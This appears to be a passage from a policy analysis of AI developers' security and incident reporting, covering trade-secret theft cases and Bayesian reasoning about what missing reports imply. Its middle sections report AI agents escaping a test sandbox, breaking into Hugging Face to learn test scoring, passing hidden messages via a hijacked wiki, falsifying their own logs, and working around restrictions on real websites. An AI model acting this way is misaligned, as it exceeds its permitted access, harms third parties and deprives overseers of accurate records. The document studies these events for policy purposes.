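In late December, two days after Ding resigned, an outsider told Google about a presentation he had given in Beijing on November 24. Ding had told the investors there that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform on Google's scale. Nobody has said publicly who sent the tip. Google suspended his access within about an hour. When investigators searched his past activity, they found the earlier uploads. Google went to the FBI on January 5, 2024, and agents searched his house the next morning, one day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

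About 19 months passed between Ding's first upload and the tip, nearly five times the median of 122 days that Mandiant found for espionage. Google was bad at noticing the theft, but it could reconstruct what Ding did because it had kept its logs for far longer than the common 90 days.

If a law had required Google to report the incident on December 8, the company could honestly have written that its monitoring had detected 66 improper uploads within six days and that the employee had deleted the files. An official would probably have taken that report as evidence of good security. The indictment gives a similar impression, with its section on December 2023 headed "Google Detects DING's Exfiltration of Google Confidential Information". Google detected the 66 files itself but learned of the other thousand or more because of the tip.

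### The verdict, the acquittal and the appeal

On January 29, 2026, the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports. In August, Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

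On September 1, the judge sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

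The prosecution offered no evidence that Ding had sent the documents to anyone. His lawyers said the documents were notes to help him remember his work. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That helped Ding against the espionage charges, but it makes Google's security look worse, because someone trained by an intelligence service who did not advertise the technology on a stage would presumably have been harder to catch.

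### The "reasonable measures" test

Under American law, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others do not know it. A company that wants a former engineer convicted and the prosecutors bringing the case therefore both need the court to believe that the company's security was reasonable, so an indictment tends to list the company's controls and leave out their failures.

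The defendant has the opposite incentive. Ding's lawyers argued that Google's confidentiality labels made no sense, that some of the documents had no labels, and that Google had already published some of the information in patents. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) quotes his lawyer Grant Fondo telling the jury, "No one seemed to know what the system was." Fondo was no more neutral than the prosecutors, but each side could question the other's witnesses under oath, which nobody can do with an incident report. Outsiders lose this check when a defendant pleads guilty or a civil case settles early, because the only detailed account may then be the company's.

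The verdict is weak evidence that Google's security was good. To convict on all seven theft counts, the jury had to find that Google had reasonably protected at least some of the documents. The jury also had to mark which alleged secrets the government had proved, and according to Ding's lawyers, it rejected 97 of 112 (MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026)). That number does not show why the jurors rejected them. They may have thought that those documents were badly protected, already public or worthless to a competitor.

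The "reasonable measures" test also sets a much lower standard than most security claims do. If Halden sued its engineer, it could probably meet the test with passwords, confidentiality agreements and a rule about who may open the weights, even though these wouldn't show that it could keep out a criminal gang.

### What Google was saying at the time

In July 2023, Google and six other companies promised the White House that they would invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect unreleased model weights. By then, Ding had finished most of his copying, and nobody at Google knew. On October 27, Google DeepMind and other leading AI companies published safety policies at the British government's request, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government had asked the companies to cover their security controls, including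 how they secured weights. Ding gave his presentation in Beijing four weeks after the policies were published.

Ding took no model weights, so the theft does not contradict those promises. Google may well guard weights more closely than design documents, and nobody could copy terabytes of them the way he copied text. But the promises mentioned insiders, and the case shows that Google's general monitoring of employees missed one for more than a year.

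After Ding's arrest in March 2024, Google said it had strict safeguards against trade-secret theft and had quickly referred the case to law enforcement. It did refer the case within about a week of the tip, but it did not mention in the statement that an investigator had closed an earlier inquiry or that an outsider had exposed Ding. The public learned most of this at the trial, nearly two years later.

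No reporting law seems to have required Google to say more. The state AI laws did not exist yet, and they would not have covered the theft, since Ding took no model weights and injured nobody. The SEC's four-day rule had been in force for less than two weeks, and Alphabet, then worth about $1.75 trillion, could easily have decided that the documents were not material to its investors. Today, as a large cloud provider, Google would probably have to report such a theft confidentially to a European authority under NIS2.

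### xAI's lawsuits

In August 2025, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that Li had copied confidential files to a personal storage system in July, around the time Li sold about $7 million of xAI shares. The company said it discovered the copying a few weeks later, when it reviewed logs from its security software.

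xAI also said that Li had admitted taking files, partly in a handwritten statement. Outsiders know about that admission through the company that is suing. A judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI, but such an order protects the plaintiff while a case continues and does not establish that the defendant stole anything.

If xAI's account is right, it noticed the copying far sooner than Google noticed Ding's, but its software evidently recorded the transfer without stopping it. That is hard to reconcile with the risk management framework that xAI published on August 20, eight days before it sued and, by its own account, after it had confronted Li. In it, xAI stated that its security was good enough to prevent a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. xAI could reply that "critical" information means the weights,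 which Li is not publicly accused of taking. The claim would then be true but narrower than most readers would suppose.

In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI as well. It alleged that OpenAI had hired Li and other xAI employees to obtain source code and knowledge about building data centres quickly. OpenAI denied wanting anyone's secrets and called the suit part of Elon Musk's harassment of the company. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but let xAI file a new version. She thought the original complaint described the actions of departing employees rather than OpenAI's, so her ruling did not settle whether the employees took anything.

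When a plaintiff in xAI's position accuses more employees of taking its secrets, it strengthens its claim of a campaign by a competitor but also makes its own security controls look weaker.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On October 9, 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room that the company's executives use. 凤凰网 reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

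*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the criminal complaint. OpenAI's staff found the recorder behind a television on September 30 and concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Its contents were encrypted. According to the Justice Department, executives regularly used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. The complaint says that the engineer had no authority to enter the room or join meetings there, and that cameras recorded him near the room on several dates. It also says that he returned on October 5 and seemed to look behind the television. That day, OpenAI's security team found a similar recorder in a bag that held his wallet.

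If these dates are right, OpenAI found the device very quickly. It has not said whether staff were searching for such devices or found this one by chance, which matters a great deal for judging its security. The October 5 visit is also hard to interpret. Either the room was still open to someone with no right to be there, or investigators were waiting to see who would come back.

OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). The safeguards in its May framework, such as encryption and approval by several people, protect files and would not stop someone from recording a meeting. The case therefore hardly tests OpenAI's claims about its weights, though it does concern the company's research secrets.

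SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report the recorder. The public heard about it within two weeks because prosecutors charged someone. In Ding's case, prosecutors filed charges more than two months after Google learned about his presentation.

### Why these cases are a biased sample

A theft reaches court only if the company notices it, can prove who did it and wants the case to be public. Suppose 12 engineers at leading developers copy secrets over three years. Their employers notice five of the thefts, can prove who committed three, and take one to court. An outsider judging only by court records would see one theft, which the company noticed, and conclude that companies notice every theft, when they actually noticed five of the 12.

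The cases also overrepresent careless thieves. Ding put Google's name on his slides and spoke at a public event. Someone who copied the same files and then worked quietly for a competitor might never have prompted a tip.

Companies have good reasons to avoid court even when they could win. Google's security staff had to explain their failure in front of reporters. A company can spare its staff this by quietly dismissing an employee or settling. xAI may have been unusually willing to sue because Musk was already in a long legal fight with OpenAI. That rivalry helps explain why outsiders know about xAI's allegations and not about similar disputes elsewhere, though it doesn't make the allegations false.

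Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring. The Wire China describes the theft at Google as exactly the kind of case the Justice Department wanted after several failed prosecutions of academics drew criticism. An engineer who took the same documents to an American competitor might have faced only a civil suit, or no legal action. Counting criminal cases could therefore overstate China's share of all thefts.

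Even a trial leaves out much of what outsiders would want to know. Courts can seal documents and limit who sees them, because a fully public trial would reveal the secrets it is supposed to protect. The Ding indictment describes each category of stolen information in only a sentence or two. Jurors saw the documents, but outsiders cannot judge for themselves how valuable they were.

The evidence also arrives late. Ding made his first upload in May 2022, the public learned of the theft in March 2024, and Google's staff explained the failure in January 2026. The company had two years to fix the problem before its staff testified. Their testimony is good evidence about Google's security in 2022 and 2023, but customers and officials still have to ask Google whether the same theft would work today.

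Foreign governments are the attackers least likely to appear in a verdict. In 2011, the United States brought an economic espionage case that led to long arguments over whether prosecutors could pursue foreign state-owned companies. The Justice Department permanently dropped the case in July 2026. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* observes that a criminal court is often the hardest place to get a result. If Halden's engineer had reached the country that recruited him before anyone noticed the theft, prosecutors could have charged him in his absence, but Halden's security staff would probably not have had to testify at a trial.

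## What the 2026 OpenAI incidents showed about the reporting laws

The AI reporting laws had their first real test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California decided that its law did not require a report. Most of what the public knows came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's voluntary statements and outside researchers.

The incident is relevant to OpenAI's security claims, even though nobody stole its model weights, because it exposed weak isolation and poor monitoring inside the company. A developer that cannot control what leaves its research systems, or does not act on its own alarms, will also struggle to stop someone from copying its weights.

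### Who knew what, and when

During internal tests of their hacking ability, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment, coordinated through an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
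|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents reached the internet without permission and left each other messages | One internal OpenAI team, which saw some of this |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue | OpenAI's incident responders |
| July 5 | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal service, and shut it down | OpenAI's security team, which told the software's maker about a flaw the next day |
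| July 7 | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests | OpenAI |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the intrusion |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| July 20 | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced its role | The public |

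Sources disagree about when the attack began. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, says the agents entered Hugging Face's servers on July 9. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, dates the escape from the test environment to around July 9 and the attack on Hugging Face to July 11 to 13. According to OpenAI's later and more detailed chronology, the escape began on July 8, when the agents regained internet access, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on July 11, so July 9 is too early for the break-in.

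These dates don't include the first misuse of a Hugging Face account. OpenAI found that on May 13 an agent had used a Hugging Face user's exposed login token, and that on May 26 other agents had used six more. It has no evidence connecting the May 26 activity to the July break-in.

### What the case says about OpenAI's security

OpenAI's alarms went off on June 27, July 5 and July 19, but staff did not respond adequately to the first two. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's report shows that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. Another team had seen agents using it in late May.

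On May 28, about two days after agents first reached the internet, OpenAI published the framework that lists continuous monitoring among its protections for unreleased weights. That statement may well be true, since the agents were in a research environment and OpenAI may guard its weights more closely. But monitoring protects weights only if the person who receives an alert understands it and can stop the transfer. If Halden's alarm had gone off in the second week of the gang's theft and an engineer had let the copying continue, Halden would still have lost its weights despite the monitoring.

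The alert on July 19 did not mention Hugging Face either. It was about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, where agents had by then gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to work out what its agents had done. It made the connection on July 20, after its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after being broken into, and it had found the address of an OpenAI system in its investigation.

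Afterwards, OpenAI moved the research model's weights to restricted storage and promised tighter control over access to model weights in general. These steps suggest that OpenAI saw room for improvement, but they don't show that the agents had reached any weights.

### Why California received no report

Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told the August 10 hearing that OpenAI's incident did not meet SB 53's threshold. According to the CalMatters transcript, he also acknowledged that the recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had become known through "voluntary public disclosure". OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, declined to classify the incident legally until the company had finished investigating it.

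Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm of a sort that nobody suffered here. That left the category for deceptive models, which Arnold and Llerena went through element by element in July:

- **Deception of the developer:** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information. But they may simply have used every means available, and outsiders did not yet know whether they had tried to hide it.
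- **No test designed to provoke the behaviour:** OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on assigned targets, and apparently never contemplated an attack on a real company. This element was arguably met.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk:** This was the hardest element to satisfy, because the break-in injured nobody and caused limited financial harm.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the second element more strictly, describing the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the wording better, because SB 53 excludes deception only in a test designed to elicit it, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability.

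Evidence on the first element came after Snow had testified. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records they evaluated contained some successful, small-scale falsification. This makes the argument for deception considerably stronger than it was in July. But the agents' recorded reasoning was about fooling an automated scorer, not people, so OpenAI could still deny that the agents were subverting its "controls or monitoring".

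On the third element, California could point out that OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. OpenAI could answer that a warning about future models does not show that this incident materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Cal OES apparently did not change its view after the August findings.

If the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have had to send the state a short description by August 4, 15 days after it linked its agents to the break-in. By then it had told the public more than California's form requires. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that OpenAI's promised post-mortem would probably help the state more than anything it would get under SB 53.

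A report about the early warnings would have been more useful. If the 15-day reporting period had started when an OpenAI team saw agents on the internet in late May, the state would have learned about the agents around June 10. It could then have asked what the company was doing about them a month before the break-in.

### What the Commission heard

European Commission officials told reporters on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had privately informed the Commission of their incidents before announcing them, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on July 20 and went public on July 21, so it must have told the Commission about the agents' role within about a day.

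The officials described these contacts as briefings and said they would consider whether to follow up more formally. They did not say that either company had filed a serious incident report under the AI Act. OpenAI may not have been required to file one, since lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers unreleased research models. The Commission was due to gain the power to fine the companies on August 2, which may have encouraged them to get in touch, though a company in OpenAI's position would have had good reason to do so anyway.

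The briefing informed officials sooner, but it did not inform the public at all. It also came after the break-in was over, so it could not have helped Hugging Face.

### The inquiry by METR and Redwood

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the incident: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it and received more than a thousand unredacted records of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

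The inquiry covered the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, July 7 to 13, which the researchers focused on. Either way, the period began a month after an OpenAI team had seen the first signs of trouble and ended six days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover what had happened.

OpenAI's own conduct was largely outside the scope of the researchers' work. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's investigation or its planned remedies. They did not check the claims in OpenAI's technical report or see it before it came out. The June 27 decision to let the test continue fell within the 18 days, but the public has only OpenAI's account of it.

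This makes the inquiry good evidence about the agents but weak evidence about the company's security. However, the inquiry also found that the intruders had falsified some of their logs, which matters for security reports in general because companies reconstruct intrusions from logs. An official reading a report based on such logs would want to know whether the intruder could have changed them.

The redaction terms were better than the scope. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the researchers could say whether the redactions mattered. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers of a company's own redacted report usually get no such independent assurance.

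Parse, a research group that had not been invited to investigate, published a technical reconstruction of the agents' activity on September 25, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*. The entry describes nearly a million shortened web links that the agents created for the attack, and attempts to read Hugging Face's private Slack messages. OpenAI said the findings were consistent with activity it was already investigating. It had published what it called its full technical report a month earlier, so even a long voluntary account was not final.

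### The German wiki

Outside researchers also discovered an earlier incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to each other. The agents left roughly 18,000 posts, an average of about 300 a day, on a website anyone could visit. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that none of the monitoring in place caught this.

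This incident did not involve weights either, and wiki posts hold too little data to be a practical way to steal them. If each post held ten kilobytes, all 18,000 would hold 180 megabytes, less than a hundredth of a percent of Halden's two terabytes. But that is more than enough for passwords or a description of a new training method, so OpenAI's failure to notice the posts is more worrying for its research secrets than for its weights.

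OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on September 5, after Reuters had connected the company to it. According to TNW, Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. If so, they probably knew when the company published its report on Hugging Face on August 26. Mission Local described the incident in September as previously undisclosed, so OpenAI evidently had not disclosed it when it published that report.

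OpenAI said it was past time for the industry to agree on standards for reporting such events, and promised its own disclosure framework within weeks. According to PYMNTS, it also said that no established standard covered the disclosure of unintended behaviour during training, testing or use. This is a fair description of the law. The agents had hurt nobody and stolen nothing, so SB 53 did not require a report, and the AI Act probably did not either.

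OpenAI nonetheless filed an incident report with the Commission, as the spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed later in September, but he would not say when it had arrived. The date matters because the Act allows no "undue delay", and the agents had taken over the wiki in the spring. If OpenAI filed after September 5, the Commission may have learned of the incident from the press. If it filed earlier, the reporting system worked as intended, but the public still had to wait for the researchers to disclose the incident because the reports are confidential.

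Regnier said that in such reports companies must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they plan to take. This suggests officials were reading the report for its substance. Outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met that standard, or whether it explained why nobody had noticed the posts.

OpenAI disclosed at least one incident without waiting for others to expose it. The day before it admitted its role in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a test environment and posted to the software site GitHub, KQED reports. But in the two larger cases, an outsider had already found the evidence by the time OpenAI spoke publicly.

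### Anthropic's October disclosures

Anthropic had announced intrusions in July. On October 9, it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

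In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little damage. But they called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable", Fortune and *The Business Times* reported in October.

Anthropic's search of its cybersecurity tests in July would not have found misbehaviour in other kinds of test. On August 10, Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told California legislators that "for now" the company was running only evaluations without open internet access. The later disclosure appears to conflict with that statement, though she may have meant only cybersecurity evaluations, or the company may have restored access afterwards. An outsider who relied on her testimony would have thought the problem was resolved, but Anthropic did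 not suspend access everywhere until two months later.

SB 53 would not have required a report about the false tip, which injured nobody. The law might not have applied to the model either, because Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models. Guru testified that one of the models in the July intrusions was not a frontier model, and she suggested that legislators consider whether the law's computing threshold was too high.

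These incidents show that Anthropic could take months to learn what its own systems had sent to the outside world, even while it was looking for such problems. Like the German wiki, they provide little evidence about how well a company guards its weights.

### Investigations and California's lawsuit

State attorneys general did more with the public disclosures than the reporting office could under SB 53. In August, Alabama opened an investigation into whether OpenAI had violated consumer protection law (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

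California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his own investigation in September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a *Politico* report, notes that Bonta signed a binding agreement with OpenAI when it restructured in 2025. The agreement included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Bonta could therefore compare the company's conduct with specific promises.

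Bonta's office then subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about the security of its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. California sued on November 16. The state wants a court to order changes at the company, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta blames the Hugging Face break-in on a lack of safeguards, CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports. Bonk's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes his accusation that OpenAI made agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary".

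These are one side's accusations, but the lawsuit could test them more thoroughly than an incident report would. If the case reaches depositions or trial, OpenAI's staff may have to explain under oath why they let the test continue on June 27, much as Google's security staff had to explain how they missed Ding.

The lawsuit could also lead other companies to disclose less. OpenAI published its account of the missed warnings on August 26, and news of Bonta's investigation came within two weeks. Bonta said his office had been engaged with the incident from the start, so he might have investigated even without the account. Still, a lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that a shorter post-mortem would be safer.

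### Where the answers came from

By December, the public had at least partial answers to those of Arnold and Llerena's questions that bear most directly on OpenAI's security:

| Question | Answer | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| How did OpenAI discover the break-in? | Through an alert about its own systems and a comparison of credentials with Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| How long did that take? | Nine days from the start of the break-in | Hugging Face and OpenAI |
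| Had there been earlier warnings? | Yes, from monitoring tools and from two employees | OpenAI for the tools, the *New York Times* for the employees |
| Had OpenAI secured the test environment adequately? | OpenAI concedes that some controls needed strengthening | OpenAI; METR and Redwood did not assess this |
| How quickly did OpenAI tell Hugging Face? | On the day it made the link | OpenAI |

None of these answers came from a report under SB 53. California's reporting office worked with the companies and briefed them on their duties, but it relied on information they had chosen to share. The EU's system did somewhat better, because the Commission received an early briefing about Hugging Face and a formal report about the wiki. Both may have contained answers the public doesn't have.

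OpenAI gave the most detail, including facts that embarrassed it, but only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. Hugging Face could announce it because it was a victim with its own logs and its own reasons to speak. Someone could copy Halden's weights without breaking into any other company, so there might be no second victim to notice and announce the theft.

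## How much a report, or the absence of one, should change an outsider's view

Learning of an intrusion at an AI company should change an outsider's view of its security a great deal, but a year without a report should hardly change it at all. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, can show how big the difference is. The figures used here are illustrative because nobody knows how often thieves get into AI companies. The results show how the steps from intrusion to report work together, and they don't measure any real company's security.

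### Counting reports and silent years

Suppose every AI company is either well secured or weak. In a given year, intruders succeed against 2% of the secure companies and 30% of the weak ones. An outsider thinks Halden is equally likely to be either kind. Companies notice half of all intrusions, and the law's trigger covers 10% of intrusions. Companies report 80% of the intrusions that they notice and that the trigger covers, and the outsider hears about every reported intrusion.

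Among 10,000 weak companies and 10,000 secure ones, intruders get into 3,000 of the weak companies and 200 of the secure ones. The companies notice 1,500 and 100 of these intrusions, the trigger covers 150 and 10 of those, and the outsider hears about 120 and 8. Of those 128 reports, 120 come from weak companies, so a report about Halden raises the probability that it is weak from 50% to about 94%.

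The outsider hears nothing from the other 9,880 weak companies and 9,992 secure ones. Weak companies make up 49.7% of this group, so a year without a report lowers the probability that Halden is weak from 50% to 49.7%.

Bayes' rule shows how much a report should change an outsider's view. *Introduction to Bayes rule odds form* explains the rule with patients who take a medical test. The odds that a patient is sick, given the result, are the odds beforehand multiplied by how much likelier that result is for a sick patient than for a healthy one. If a weak company has a 1.2% chance of producing a report in a year and a secure one has a 0.08% chance, a report is 15 times likelier from the weak company. A report should therefore move an outsider from even odds that the company is weak to odds of 15 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

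| | Trigger covers 10% of intrusions | Trigger covers all intrusions | Trigger covers all, but weak companies notice fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from 10,000 weak companies | 120 | 1,200 | 720 |
| Reports from 10,000 secure companies | 8 | 80 | 144 |
| Chance that Halden is weak after a report | 94% | 94% | 83% |
| Chance that Halden is weak after a silent year | 49.7% | 47.0% | 48.5% |

If the trigger covers every intrusion, both kinds of company file ten times as many reports. Each report is as strong a sign of weak security as before, because weak companies still file 15 times as many as secure ones. Silence is slightly stronger evidence of good security, because 1,200 weak companies are no longer silent. But even if companies noticed and reported every intrusion, a silent year would only lower the probability that a company is weak to about 42%, since 70% of weak companies have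 no intrusion in a given year.

In the last column, the two kinds of company are no longer equally good at noticing intruders. Secure companies notice 90% of intrusions and weak ones 30%, because a company that guards its weights badly probably monitors them badly too. Weak companies still suffer 15 times as many intrusions but notice them a third as often, so they file only five times as many reports. A report is then weaker evidence against a company, because it also shows that the company was paying attention. Silence is also weaker evidence of security, because the silent companies now include more weak ones that missed a theft.

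The detection figure matters a lot, and outsiders know little about it. The 50% in the first two columns is close to Mandiant's figure of 52%, which leaves out intrusions that nobody ever noticed. *AI Security Priorities* recommends exercises that simulate a theft of model weights. Outsiders who knew how often a company detected the simulated thefts could use that rate as a better estimate in the calculation.

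The 80% is too high if the outsider is a member of the public, because the reports are confidential. If the public heard about only 8% of the intrusions that companies notice and have to report, a trigger that covered every intrusion would leave the public's estimate at 49.7% after a year with no news of one, the same as the narrow trigger in the first column.

Anonymous summaries, such as the yearly ones from Cal OES, also lose most of the information. Suppose the first summary covered five developers under the full trigger and mentioned exactly one incident. A reader who didn't know which developer had reported it should raise the probability that Halden is weak from 50% to about 56%, while an official who saw Halden's name on the report would raise it to 94%.

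### What silence means

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) shows that, despite the common saying, absence of evidence is usually evidence of absence if somebody has looked for the evidence. Someone who checks the snow around a cabin and finds no bear tracks has some reason to think that no bear has visited. But they have no such reason if they never looked, or if a friend at the cabin always covers up the tracks. Similarly, a company's clean record is no evidence that it has avoided breaches if the company never searches its logs or would hide whatever it found.

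The absence of a report can be strong or weak evidence that no incident occurred, depending on how likely a report would have been if one had. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit* gives an example of each. If a bus should come every ten minutes and none has come for half an hour, the buses probably aren't running. If a suspect doesn't confess, that is only slight evidence of innocence, because guilty suspects often don't confess either.

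The post gives a formula for how much a year without a report should change the odds that a company is secure. Let *p* be the chance that a weak company produces a report in a year, and let *r* be how many times likelier a report is from a weak company than from a secure one. A year without a report multiplies the odds that the company is secure by (1 − *p*/*r*) / (1 − *p*). With the narrow trigger, *p* is 1.2% and *r* is 15, so the odds rise by a factor of 1.01. With the full trigger, *p* is 12% and the factor is 1.13. As *p* approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 and the absence of a report becomes uninformative. Under either trigger, a year without a report is only weak evidence that an AI company is secure.

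*Learning From What You Don't Observe* (Peot and Shachter, 2013) studies the same problem in medical diagnosis. If a doctor asks what is wrong and the patient mentions only a rash, the patient probably doesn't have severe chest pain, because most people would mention it. But the doctor can't conclude much about a subtle symptom that patients tend to leave out. Similarly, an outsider can't conclude much when a company in California doesn't mention a theft of model weights, because it usually has no duty to do so.

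An official can also question a company directly, as a doctor can ask a patient about the chest pain. The European Commission did something similar when it asked developers about protecting their models from theft. Suppose an official asks Halden whether it has noticed any intrusion this year, and Halden truthfully answers no. That answer also covers intrusions that fall outside the narrow reporting trigger, so with 50% detection the probability that Halden is weak falls to about 46%, compared with 49.7% if it had only filed nothing under that trigger. This result depends on Halden answering honestly. Peot and Shachter assume that patients don't lie or answer strategically, which is a safer assumption about patients than about a company that may want to hide a theft.

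An outsider who distrusts AI companies might mistakenly treat the absence of reports as a sign of guilt. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, on the website Read the Sequences, gives an example of this mistake. In February 1942, Earl Warren, later governor of California, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". But if sabotage would have been evidence of a conspiracy, its absence was at least slight evidence against one.

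The same rule applies to Halden. With the full trigger and 50% detection, the outsider has a 6.4% chance of seeing a report, which would raise the probability of weakness to about 94%. The outsider has a 93.6% chance of seeing none, which would lower it to 47.0%. Weighted by their chances, these two probabilities average 50%, the outsider's starting estimate. If silence also raised the outsider's suspicion, both outcomes would count against Halden, and the outsider should have been more suspicious from the start.

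Silence could count against a company in one unusual case. If weak companies noticed only 3% of intrusions and secure ones noticed 90%, weak companies would file half as many reports as secure ones. A report would then lower the probability that Halden was weak to 33%, and a year without one would raise it to 50.2%. An outsider who treats silence as suspicious therefore needs a reason to think that weak companies notice almost no intrusions.

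### Why silent years add up slowly

Each year without a report multiplies the odds by the same factor. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains that taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so each such year adds the same amount of evidence. With the narrow trigger, that amount is tiny, no matter how many years have already passed.

| Silent years in a row | Trigger covers 10% of intrusions | Trigger covers all intrusions | Trigger covers all, but weak companies notice fewer |
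|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.7% | 47.0% | 48.5% |
| 5 | 48.6% | 35.5% | 42.5% |
| 10 | 47.2% | 23.2% | 35.4% |
| 20 | 44.4% | 8.3% | 23.1% |

With the narrow trigger, Halden would need 98 years without a report to lower an outsider's estimate of the probability that it is weak to 25%. If it had filed one report, it would need about 240 years without another to bring that estimate back to 50%, or about 23 years with the full trigger and equal detection.

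Even the faster columns overstate how much silence should reassure an outsider, because they assume that the company stays the same throughout. In ten years, Halden would replace its models, most of its staff and probably its data centres, and it would face different attackers. Good security in the first year is weak evidence of good security in the tenth. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, so California doesn't yet have a full year of silence from any company.

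The outsider's prior belief therefore matters more than the silence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) similarly warns that when testers of self-driving cars have seen few or no failures, their conclusions depend heavily on their initial assumptions. Suppose a critic of Halden puts the chance that it is weak at 80%, and an admirer puts it at 20%. After a silent year under the full trigger, the critic is at 78% and the admirer at 18%, so they disagree about as much as before. After a report, they would be at 98% and 79%.

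The same caution applies to the industry as a whole. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, presumably not counting leaks such as LLaMA's. This is mildly reassuring, but no state AI law required reports at that time, and a theft has to pass through almost the whole chain of detection, reporting and disclosure before anyone can confirm it publicly.

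### Which claim an incident tests

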